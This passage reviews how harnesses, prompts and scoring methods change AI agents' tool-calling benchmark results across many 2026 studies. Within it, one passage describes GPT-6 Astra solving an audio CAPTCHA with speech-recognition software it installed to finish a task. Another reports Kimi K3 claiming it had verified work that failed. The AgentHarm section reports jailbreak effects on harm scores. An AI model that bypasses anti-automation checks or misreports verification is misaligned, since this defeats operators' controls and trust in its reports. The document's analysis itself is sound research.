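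The comparison still depended on the settings, despite equal treatment within each version. The same caution applies to results from other harnesses. EvalScope's adaptation of *MCP-Atlas*, for example, runs the tasks zero-shot in a different evaluation framework, and its documentation contains no claim that the scores are equivalent to those on Scale AI's leaderboard.

### Tasks on which o3 Pro called no tool

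o3 Pro failed 55.5 per cent of the tasks. Bandi and colleagues attribute 40.1 per cent of these failures mainly to the model answering without calling a tool, which amounts to 22.3 per cent of all tasks (0.555 × 0.401). If every pass involved tools, o3 Pro used them on the remaining 77.7 per cent, and its pass rate on those tasks was

44.5 / 77.7 = 57 per cent

The assumption is reasonable because the tasks are designed to be impossible to answer from memory. But if o3 Pro passed 5 per cent of all tasks without a tool, the estimate falls to 54 per cent.

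The figure of 40.1 per cent is less certain because it comes from a judge model that reads each failed run and chooses one main cause from a list of 11. It is not a direct count of runs without calls. The pass rate with tools would be 53 per cent if the true share were 30 per cent, and 62 per cent if it were 50 per cent.

The estimate also does not predict how well o3 Pro would do if it always used its tools, because the tasks on which it made no call may be harder or easier for it than the rest. A score of 57 per cent would move it from 19th to about 16th place if no other model improved. Others might well improve, because missing tool calls were also common under the old settings, where they made up an average of 36 per cent of failures across 13 models.

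A default reluctance to call tools is a real property of the released model, and a company that adds no instructions will have to deal with it. It is not a weakness in handling faults, however, because a model that calls no tool encounters none. Whether it affects a robustness score depends on the measure. Suppose that injected faults cost o3 Pro a fifth of its successes:

| Invented example | Clean score | Disturbed score | Drop in points | Retention ratio |
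|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its default reluctance | 44.5 | 35.6 | 8.9 | 0.80 |
| If it always used tools | 57.2 | 45.8 | 11.4 | 0.80 |

The reluctance lowers the disturbed score, so the model looks less robust by that measure, but more robust by the drop, which gets smaller. Only the retention ratio is unaffected, unless the model can answer some tasks from memory. Faults cannot affect those answers, so the ratio would rise.

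Models' reluctance to call tools would hardly be inherent if one sentence in the prompt removed it. Bandi and colleagues recommend research into prompts or training that would make models call tools more often, but they report no run with such a prompt. The closest evidence from OpenAI is GPT-4.1's gain on coding tasks, but this gain cannot be attributed to the instruction to use tools because the same prompt also told the model to plan and to keep going.

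### AgentHarm's exceptions for single models

In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues took a less uniform approach in AgentHarm. Its harm score reflects how far an agent gets with requests such as ordering a forged passport. The plain loop let every model output up to 4,096 tokens. Llama 3.1 models often made syntax errors in their tool calls, so the researchers gave them a special prompt. For Gemini models, they left out about 16 per cent of the behaviours because the interface returned an error when a call had no arguments.

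These exceptions suit the benchmark's purpose. An agent that cannot write a valid call cannot do much harm, so Llama might have looked safer without the special prompt. Gemini might also have looked safer if its interface errors had been counted as uncompleted tasks.

But the exceptions also make comparisons harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a harm score of 15.7 per cent on the tasks it ran. On the full set, its score could have been between about 13 per cent, if it had completed none of the missing tasks, and 29 per cent, if it had completed them all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5 per cent, so the results don't show which of the two was more resistant to harmful requests. Nobody knows how much the other models' scores would have changed if the researchers had tuned a special prompt for each of them too.

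AgentHarm also provides evidence that a short addition to the prompt can greatly change a model's default behaviour. A prompt that encouraged refusals cut GPT-4o's harm score from 48.4 to 16.6 per cent, but lowered Mistral Large 2's only from 82.2 to 69.1. When the researchers also used a jailbreak, a text meant to get around safety training, the refusal prompt reversed the order of two models. GPT-4o's score fell from 72.7 to 9.5 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.7 to 29.4. An instruction to use tools might therefore help o3 Pro a great deal, but the refusal prompt's effect varied so much between models that these results are a poor guide to how much.

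Many native interfaces also have a setting that forces the model to call a tool. This might get o3 Pro to call tools when it otherwise would not, without a change to the prompt. In AgentHarm, however, forcing tool calls also made most models refuse fewer harmful requests. The researchers could not use the setting with Gemini or Llama, so they repeated those models' ordinary scores.

### ToolFailBench's identical prompts and limits

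*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) makes no adjustments for individual models. The benchmark covers five fields, including finance and medicine, and uses the same system prompt for all models within each field. Every model runs at temperature 0, which makes it choose the most probable next token, and can write at most 1,024 tokens. The models still receive their tools through structured interfaces, so the design holds only the wording and the decoding settings equal.

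Of the 1,000 tasks, 750 require a tool. The tool returns an invented value that differs from what the model probably learned in training, such as an unexpected share price, and the model has to report that value. The other 250 are control tasks that the model should answer directly. Grok-4.3 did best of the 19 ranked models, using tools correctly in 86.3 per cent of the tasks that required them.

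Unlike MCP-Atlas, ToolFailBench has a finance prompt that tells the model to call the relevant tool whenever a user wants a specific value and "not answer from memory." Across all five fields, the models still skipped between 11.8 and 28.5 per cent of the required calls. GPT-5.4 Mini, the only OpenAI model in the ranking, skipped 14.2 per cent. Soni did not run the tasks without the instruction, so the results don't show how many calls it added. The skipped calls include refusals and calls that a model wrote as ordinary text, which the harness did not run.

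The control tasks show that an instruction can fail to change a model's default behaviour. The finance prompt explains when not to call a tool, and 17 models made unnecessary calls in fewer than 2 per cent of the control tasks, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in 77.7 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 98.4 per cent. o3 Pro has the opposite tendency and omits calls it should make. An instruction would probably lead it to make some of them, but the available evidence is not enough to estimate how many.

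A shared prompt can also determine which behaviour looks robust. Soni's finance prompt instructs models to treat the tool's result as the truth, even if it seems wrong, and to express any doubt only after reporting it. This suits a test of whether a model uses what it receives. But in a test with damaged data, a model that followed this instruction would report even a negative share price. The prompt also forbids repeating a failed call with the same arguments, which would rule out the simplest response to a time-out, trying again. It contains two worked examples, one with a tool and one without, so the finance test is not zero-shot in the prompting sense.

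The limit of 1,024 tokens leaves plenty of room for the short answers the prompt requests, but it is more likely to harm models that write out long reasoning first. If that reasoning counts towards the limit, a model may run out of tokens before it calls a tool, and the benchmark would record the tool as skipped.

The results neither confirm nor rule this out. Grok-4-1-Fast-Reasoning came second, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B did as well as the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, so the limit clearly did not severely impair every reasoning model. But Qwen3.5-27B, which can also reason before it answers, skipped 21.6 per cent of the required calls, compared with 12.1 per cent for the older Qwen2.5-32B. It ignored the tool's result in only 0.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 4.4 per cent for the older model. Reasoning cut off before the call would produce this pattern, but so would a weaker tendency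 to call tools. Soni does not report a rerun with a higher limit, which could distinguish the two explanations.

Soni also tested QwQ-32B at a temperature above 0. The number of runs in which the model got stuck repeating itself fell from 34 to 22 out of 1,000, but the score rose by only 0.1 points, or one task, so temperature 0 barely lowered this model's score.

Soni ran 22 models with this setup but left three out of the ranking. One produced invalid text because of a mismatch in its chat template or in the software that turns tokens into text. The other two, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, made no valid tool calls on the tasks that required them, and Soni suspects that the parser contributed to Mistral's failure. Leaving these models out avoids blaming them for possible setup faults, but it also removes the models that fitted the shared setup worst, so the ranking of the remaining 19 makes that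 setup look more suitable for all models than it was.

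## A developer's own harness against the alternatives

Some developers publish a complete harness for their models as well as a tool interface. Anthropic's is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex, both built for coding. A tester who fully follows the developers' recommendations would run Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. In experiments from 2026, neither Claude nor GPT reliably scored higher in its developer's harness than in others. Changing the harness usually moved a score by a few points, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but some models gained or lost 10 to 30 points in a particular harness.

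The experiments injected no faults, but the agents ran into many natural ones, such as commands that never finished. The logs show whether the model or the harness handled them.

### Twenty-two pairings on three benchmarks

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in each of four harnesses. OpenHands and openJiuwen serve models from many developers, PI is a minimal harness with four tools, and DeepSeek Harness (DSH) comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The researchers also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. They tested all 22 model-harness pairings on three benchmarks, for a total of 66 configurations: TUA-Bench (120 general terminal tasks), ALE-CLI (99 professional tasks) and Terminal-Bench 4 (63 hard command-line tasks).

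On Terminal-Bench 4, the harness determined which of the two best-known models came out ahead:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | −12.7 |
| DSH | 34.9 | 52.4 | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | −30.2 |
| Developer's own | 49.2 | 55.6 | −6.3 |

The four scores for OpenHands and PI are a real example of the attribution problem. Claude scores 27 points lower in PI than in OpenHands, and GPT scores 11 points lower in OpenHands than in PI. Someone who saw only each model's score in its best harness, where the gap is 3.2 points, might conclude that the two models are about equally good and that the harness hardly matters. If each model were tested only in its developer's own harness, GPT would lead by 6.3 points.

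Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so the standard error of a difference on this benchmark is about 9 points. Claude's lead of 7.94 points in OpenHands amounts to five tasks and could be due to chance, but GPT's lead of 30.16 points in PI is very unlikely to be. It is uncertain whether the ranking reverses, but the size of the gap clearly depends on the harness. Moving from OpenHands to PI also shifted the gap towards GPT on the other benchmarks, though by less (11.4 points on TUA-Bench and 7.5 on ALE-CLI).

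Claude scored highest in Claude Code on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points lower in Claude Code than in OpenHands. GPT never scored highest in Codex, where it was 2.2 to 4.8 points below its score in the best alternative. Li and colleagues do not count DSH as a developer's own harness, although DeepSeek makes it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest in DSH on two benchmarks and highest in it on Terminal-Bench 4, where the margin was a single task.

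A developer's own harness came first in three of nine comparisons. If all the harnesses were equally good, it would come first about twice, because each model was run in only four or five harnesses. Beating the best alternative is also hard because the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. The results don't indicate that developers' own harnesses are worse than others, but they don't support assuming that a model performs best in its developer's harness.

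Some harnesses also did not run as released. openJiuwen is a framework without a ready-made coding agent, so the researchers assembled one from its parts. On TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4, they also added a message with the model's remaining time. The message may have helped on TUA-Bench, where runs end after 40 minutes and openJiuwen was the best harness for four of the five models. The researchers also raised the output limit in OpenHands, which would otherwise have been 16,000 tokens.

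### How a failure reaches the model

Li and colleagues examined ten pairs of runs to find out why the scores differed. In each pair, the same model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in PI. The runs contained 192 failures that called for a response, such as error messages and failed tests, and the model responded to 180 of them on its own initiative. It diagnosed the problem or made a targeted repair in 133 cases, and resolved the failure in 116 of those. The researchers conclude that the deciding factor was usually whether the harness returned the failure in a form the model could use.

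Unlike the other harnesses, PI has no default time limit for commands. If a command hangs and the model has not set a limit, the model receives nothing more and the run ends at the deadline. This happened in 34 runs on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench 4.

In one TUA-Bench task, Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, had to move a text box in an image. It wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the command that closes the program, so GIMP kept waiting for input. In the PI harness, Kimi received no reply and failed when the 40-minute limit ran out. In openJiuwen, it made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a time-out. Kimi then identified the missing command, checked the image, which GIMP had already saved, and passed after 11 minutes. The PI run is not evidence that Kimi cannot recover from a hung command, because PI never reported the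 hang. The success in openJiuwen was also partly luck, because GIMP had saved the image before it hung.

GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on 56 to 67 per cent of its commands in PI, which may be one reason it did so well there. In PI, a fault-injection test with hung commands would therefore measure whether a model sets time limits beforehand, while in openJiuwen it would measure whether the model can interpret a time-out message. A model that doesn't set its own time limits would have a much lower retention ratio in PI than in openJiuwen.

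OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which saves money when the agent is stuck but can end a run too early. This rule ended 55 runs, only one of which scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi had repeatedly sent an edit command without the required text. On a task about a payments system, for example, Kimi finished its design and then sent the same malformed edit four times, so OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

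The rule ended 17 per cent of Kimi's 282 runs in OpenHands. If those runs had scored Kimi's openJiuwen average, its overall OpenHands score would have risen by about 9 points, more than half of the 15-point gap between the two harnesses. This is a rough estimate, since Kimi may have sent malformed edits mostly on difficult tasks. The malformed calls are the model's errors, but Kimi avoided them in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. Its low score in OpenHands therefore reflects a weakness of the model, a tool design that exposes it, and a rule that ends the run before Kimi can correct its errors.

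Kimi's results are easier to explain from the logs than Claude's. The five models made 915 runs in PI on the two benchmarks, and 34 of them, under 4 per cent, were blocked. Claude solved 17 fewer Terminal-Bench tasks in PI than in OpenHands. Blocked runs could account for that difference only if at least half of them were Claude's, on Terminal-Bench tasks it would otherwise have solved.

Extra prompts from a harness helped only in some situations. When a response hit the output limit, PI ended the run, while openJiuwen asked the model to continue, and 48 of the 100 runs it resumed this way scored above zero. openJiuwen also tells the model to check every requirement before it finishes, but this did not decide the outcome in any pair of runs that the researchers read. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, and it ended 35 of them by reporting that it had verified everything. A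 harness can pass on an error message, but a reminder to check does not help much if the model repeats the check that missed the error. This fits the fault-injection results, in which models coped better with explicit failures than with bad data that looked normal.

A higher score may also come from behaviour an operator would not want. On one shopping task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. In PI and DSH, the run ended there with a score of zero. openJiuwen twice sent its standard message to continue working. The model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task. This would count as a recovery under a robustness measure based on task success.

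### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The features a developer builds for its own models can matter far more than the choice between coding harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so an agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, in results published on the same day in September 2026.

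With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from it. OpenAI designed both features for its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already described their effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

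The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The reasoning setting changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. Researchers studying how much reasoning helps would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which harness they used. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, partly because the model did not have to work out the same things again.

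ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every developer's model receives the same minimal interface. That interface provides all the information needed to solve a game and leaves the model to decide what to remember. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the features its developer made for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

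This division is sensible, but the Standard harness, like other shared setups, may disadvantage some models, in this case those trained to rely on preserved reasoning. The Provider Adapter is closer to the recommended setup for a developer building a product on Astra. The Standard harness is the better basis for comparing Astra with a model that has only a Standard score.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra leads by 55 percentage points instead of 92, so 37 points of the reported improvement came from the change of harness.

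### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often affects performance more than the model does. They limit this claim to long tasks and to leading models of similar ability. They call on researchers to disclose the harness with every score, and to compare models either in one specified harness or across a grid of models and harnesses.

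Their proposed measure compares the variance of each model's scores across harnesses, averaged over models, with the variance of scores across models within each harness, averaged over harnesses. If scores varied more across models than across harnesses, on long tasks and with comparable models, that would count against their thesis.

Some of their published evidence only weakly supports a general claim. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, six leading models score within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code. But comparing only leading models makes the gap between models small, and the authors chose a harness change with a large effect. Their table of harness effects is mostly improvements that somebody had reason to publish. In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68 to 34 per cent when researchers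 replaced a harness built for software repair with a general one, but that result is little help in choosing between two good coding harnesses.

The four harnesses in which Li and colleagues ran all five models allow a fairer test. Taking the square root of each average variance gives a typical spread in points:

| Benchmark | Across harnesses, same model | Across models, same harness |
|---|---|---|
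| TUA-Bench | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| ALE-CLI | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 6.3 | 18.1 |

The harness mattered about as much as the model on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, but the model mattered much more on Terminal-Bench 4, mainly because Kimi and DeepSeek solved few tasks there in any harness. Zhang and colleagues could fairly object that these five models are not comparable on such hard tasks. With only Claude, GPT and GLM-5.3, the spreads are 6.8 points across harnesses and 9.0 across models, though chance adds to all of these figures. The grid therefore supports the cautious version of the thesis, that harness and model effects are often similar in size, but not the claim that the harness usually matters more.

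Zhang and colleagues also argue that the response to a failure is a property of the harness and does not improve with a better model. The run logs contradict this, since models started almost all the repairs and GPT-6 Astra set time limits that PI lacked. The harness determines what information a model gets about a failure, but models differ in how they use it and in how well they guard against failures beforehand.

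For most of the models in a larger study, changing the harness again changed the score about as much as changing the model. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, data and software tasks, with one run of each combination. The score is the share of the required work that the agent completed, or zero if it broke a safety rule. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. Within each harness, the best and worst of the eight models reached through commercial services were 4.8 to 11.6 points apart.

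Much of the range in scores across harnesses comes from Nanobot, which scored lowest with six of the ten models. Without it, the three GPT-5.6 models' scores vary by only about 3 points across the remaining harnesses. Harness choice still matters for other models. Kimi K3, for example, scored 60.0 in Claude Code and 69.5 in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness.

Qwen3.8-27B was the extreme case, scoring 65.1 in OpenCode but only 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so an agent must use the command line. Qwen kept calling a "read" tool that did not exist, while other models switched to the command line. These calls cannot be the main cause of the 39-point gap, because they appeared in only 33 of the 261 tasks the researchers inspected. In other runs, Qwen made the key decisions but kept reconsidering details and never wrote the required files.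 Testing Qwen only in Goose would have suggested that it can hardly do office work.

In Harness-Bench, Yao and colleagues also ran GPT models in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, which Li and colleagues did not do. All three GPT-5.6 models scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex on the general tasks. On 26 further tasks with images and other media, all three did better in Codex, by 0.4 to 12.5 points. Small differences from single runs do not establish which harness is better for GPT, but the results agree with the earlier finding that the developer's own harness has no consistent advantage.

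### A new harness compared with a plain rerun

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared changing the harness with rerunning the same setup, to separate harness effects from ordinary variation between runs. They ran seven models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. They repeated many of the runs unchanged.

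On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning an agent typically switched 13 per cent of results between pass and fail. Changing the harness also switched 13 per cent, while changing the model switched 26 per cent. The agents edited nearly the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a difference of 13 points only about half the time, so this does not show that the harness has no effect. Their larger set of 445 easier tasks is more informative. They ran four models on it, giving 12 pairwise comparisons of harnesses, and in eight of these the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within 2 points of each other.

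The study compared Claude Code, the developer's own harness, with two alternatives. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks, it scored 95.1 per cent in Claude Code and 93.1 and 93.4 in the others, a lead that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Removing the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its normal results on the hard set. Using the tools Claude was trained on had only a small effect on the score on these tasks, though Anthropic may be right that Claude works more reliably with them.

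The choice of harness did have large effects with particular models. OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set. The cause of Qwen's lower score in OpenCode probably resembles what happened in PI. When a response reaches the output limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, and OpenCode does not. Reaching the limit ended 34 of Qwen's runs in OpenCode, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, Qwen passed 99 of 146 attempts at the affected tasks, up from 86, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

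If a rerun of Terminal-Bench 4 also changed 13 per cent of outcomes, about 8 of the 63 tasks would change, but the total would typically move by only about 3 tasks because most changes cancel out. Claude's loss of 17 tasks between OpenHands and PI is far larger than that, and GPT's gain of 7 tasks is probably more than chance. The gaps between a developer's own harness and the best alternative, 5 tasks for Claude and 3 for GPT, are much less certain, especially since the alternative was the best of four.

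Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) also used repeated runs and found that the harness had a small effect on scores. In *BankerToolBench*, they gave agents 100 investment banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet, and graded the resulting files against detailed lists of criteria. They averaged three runs in each of three open-source harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 per cent, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7, so GPT-5.2 led in all three. The harness had a larger effect on time, with GPT-5.2 averaging 1,771 seconds per task in OpenHands and 977 in OpenCode.

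The researchers gave every agent the same description of the available software and files, which may have reduced the differences between harnesses. They also did not test Claude Code or Codex, so their results show only that some general harnesses are nearly interchangeable for these models.

Cost also varies more than score in other studies. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10 per cent more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task in PI and $19.94 in DSH, where it also scored lower. Giving every agent the same budget may therefore change the ranking even if the harnesses are otherwise equally good.

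### Training a model in a particular harness

A harness may suit a model because the developer trained the model in it. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, warns that a model trained in a single harness often learns to solve tasks only under that harness's conventions. It may depend on how the harness orders earlier messages, or on the harness to tell it when to stop. The developers therefore trained KAT-Coder-V2.5 in several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. If other developers do the same, a competitor's harness may be nearly as familiar to a model as its developer's own, which would help explain why the developer's own so often has no advantage.

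Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, provide evidence of how much familiarity can matter. Their system places a relay between an unmodified harness and the model. The relay records everything the model reads and writes, and the training then rewards the attempts that solved the task. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B this way and measured the gain on SWE-bench Verified:

| Harness | Gain in points |
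|---|---|
| Codex | 22.6 |
| Pi | 6.2 |
| Claude Code | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 0.6 |

The model gained almost nothing from the training in Qwen Code, its developer's own harness, but a great deal in Codex. If the training had mainly improved general programming skill, the gains should have been similar in all four harnesses. The most likely explanation is that the model already knew how to work in Qwen Code and had to learn the conventions of Codex. If so, a low score in Codex before this training would have reflected unfamiliar conventions more than the model's ability to repair software.

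Training does not always have this effect. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four harnesses. Two versions of the training raised its average score in those harnesses by 0.48 and 0.77 points, and neither gain was clearly more than chance. In a fifth harness, not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points. Scores varied more between harnesses, from an average of 2.1 per cent in Aider to 9.3 per cent in OpenHands, a difference of 7.13 points.

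Xu and colleagues trained on new attempts that the model made as it learned, while Le and colleagues mostly replayed a fixed set of old ones. Qwen3-8B also solved very few tasks in any harness, so it had few successes to learn from. Polar shows that a model can quickly overcome a poor fit with a harness, but Le and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the model and the training method. A zero-shot score in an unfamiliar harness does not show whether a model could quickly adapt to it, and neither does a comparison with a second model that was trained in that harness.

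## Fine-tuned tool-calling models on unfamiliar tools and interfaces

Developers also fine-tune models specifically for tool calling. These models can match much larger general models at choosing tools, but often do far worse when tool names or output formats differ from those in their training. For example, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, tested an agent fine-tuned on recorded tasks. When they renamed its two actions from "search" and "click" to "find" and "press", its score on a web-shopping test fell from 78.9 to 5.5.

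Training on varied interfaces reduces such losses. However, some reported losses come from the scoring method, and some reported gains come from software placed around the model.

### How BFCL scores a call

These models are usually tested on BFCL, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, call the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. Its checker converts each call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its parameters and their values, and compares the tree with a reference answer. The check needs no judge model, so it takes little compute and is repeatable. The reference lists the accepted values for each parameter, so a correct value missing from the list is marked as an error.

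The leaderboard labels entries that use native function calls "(FC)" and those that use prompt-based calls "(Prompt)", but ranks them together. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a Grok 4.1 model with native calls two places above OpenAI's o3 with prompt-based calls. The calling method can affect the score as much as the choice of model. The user who started the discussion *Why Does Function Calling Lower Model Accuracy on Berkeley Leaderboard?* pointed out that an early GPT-4 Turbo model scored 85.65 per cent with prompt-based calls and 79.65 per cent with native ones.

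Other researchers who report BFCL scores may choose between the two modes themselves. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports the better of the two results for models that support both modes, which gives those models a small advantage from chance.

The Gorilla project at Berkeley, which maintains BFCL, announced version 4 in July 2025. It added web search with error recovery, memory tasks and a test of format sensitivity, meaning how much a model's results depend on the format of the prompt. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* also lists format handling among the abilities that the benchmark tests. The format test does not count towards the overall score, however. That score is

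overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × (non-live + live + irrelevance)

where the agentic score is the average of web search and memory, "live" tasks come from users, and "irrelevance" tasks are those where no tool fits. The Grok model's published results for these categories give exactly its overall score of 69.57 per cent, which leaves no weight for format sensitivity. A model that works well in only one format can therefore still rank highly.

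Parts of BFCL also depend on a particular format. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), the evaluator for multi-turn tasks is written for calls in Python notation, so on those tasks the researchers could change the notation of the tool definitions but not of the model's calls.

### Rephrased requests and similar tools

At IBM, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested how well models cope with small changes to 200 BFCL tasks. In one condition, Llama 3.1 70B rephrased each request without changing its meaning. In another, the request stayed the same but the researchers added about three related tools, which raised the average number from 2.7 to 5.6. These are some of the results:

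| Model | Original (%) | Rephrased request (%) | Similar tools added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 95.0 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | 88.5 |

Scores fall much more when requests are rephrased, probably mostly because of the scoring method. For example, one request asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and BFCL accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. The rephrased version uses "Miami,FL". Agents entered "Miami, FL", which is correct but not on the list, so the checker rejected their calls.

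Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70 to 90 per cent of errors on the rephrased requests were mismatched parameter values. Llama 3.1 70B failed 7 of the 200 original tasks and 35 of the rephrased ones. If the same range applies to Llama, about 4 to 10 of those 35 failures had another cause, and correcting the mismatched values would have raised its score on the rephrased requests to between 95 and 98 per cent, about the same as its original score.

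The scoring method could explain at most that much of the loss, because some mismatched values may have been real mistakes. The researchers suggest accepting values with the same meaning but did not rescore the results that way, so the exact share of the loss due to scoring is unknown.

Adding tools causes smaller losses, but some of them are clear errors by the models. One agent, asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, called a tool that returns the whole league table instead of the one that looks up a single team. Granite, the smallest of the open models, lost 15 of the 200 tasks, while Qwen2.5-72B lost two.

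### A good choice of tool in the wrong format

Zhang and Zhu measured tool choice and output format separately in their International Tool Calling (ITC) benchmark. Its 17,540 tasks use 3,571 real web services and 29 languages, and 1,750 of them form the test set. The F1 scores below combine precision (the share of a model's choices that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct choices it made). For parameters, the scorer checks the tool's name, the parameter's name and its value together.

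| Model, no training on ITC | Tool choice (F1) | Parameters (F1) | Correct format (%) | Matching language (%) | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-8B | 88.30 | 74.31 | 5.53 | 74.48 | 60.7 |
| ToolACE-8B | 69.93 | 57.17 | 4.56 | 81.31 | 53.2 |
| Hammer2.1-7b | 64.44 | 32.75 | 20.71 | 86.82 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.18 | 42.71 | 96.65 | 90.51 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.01 | 81.57 | 99.83 | 97.95 | 92.1 |

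The first three models are specialised. watt-tool-8B chose tools almost as well as GPT-4o, but followed the required format in only 5.53 per cent of cases. Zhang and Zhu explain that watt-tool and ToolACE output only the tools and parameters, while ITC also requires a field for the model's reasoning.

Zhang and Zhu publish no overall score, but the last column shows how one could hide differences in tool choice. By a plain average, the general Qwen model leads watt-tool by 10 points, although it was 35 points worse at choosing tools. A company whose harness accepts watt-tool's own format would do better with watt-tool, but a harness that enforced ITC's format would reject 94 per cent of watt-tool's answers.

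The researchers describe the low format score as a weakness in "structural adherence". This is fair if the question is whether the model follows a new output format, but the score is weak evidence of the model's skill with tools. The language score is also hard to interpret. It is supposed to measure whether the reasoning field matches the user's language, but watt-tool normally omits that field, and it is unclear what text the scorer used instead.

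ITC may also favour some of the general models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote candidate references and rated one another's answers, and human experts made the final selection. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also among the tested models, so the references may partly reflect how these two models tend to answer.

### How much fine-tuning helps with other tools

Fine-tuning on ITC almost removed the differences between the four Qwen2.5 models. Their F1 scores for tool choice ranged from 47.5 to 67.2 before fine-tuning and from 97.5 to 97.8 afterwards, compared with 89.0 for GPT-4o. Unlike GPT-4o, the fine-tuned models had been trained on 15,790 tasks from the same dataset, so their higher scores don't show that a model with three billion parameters is better with tools than GPT-4o.

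Zhang and Zhu also tested the fine-tuned models on three other benchmarks. The table gives the gain in precision of tool choice over the original model:

| Gain in points | ITC | Nexus Raven | Seal-Tools | Tool-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 18.1 |
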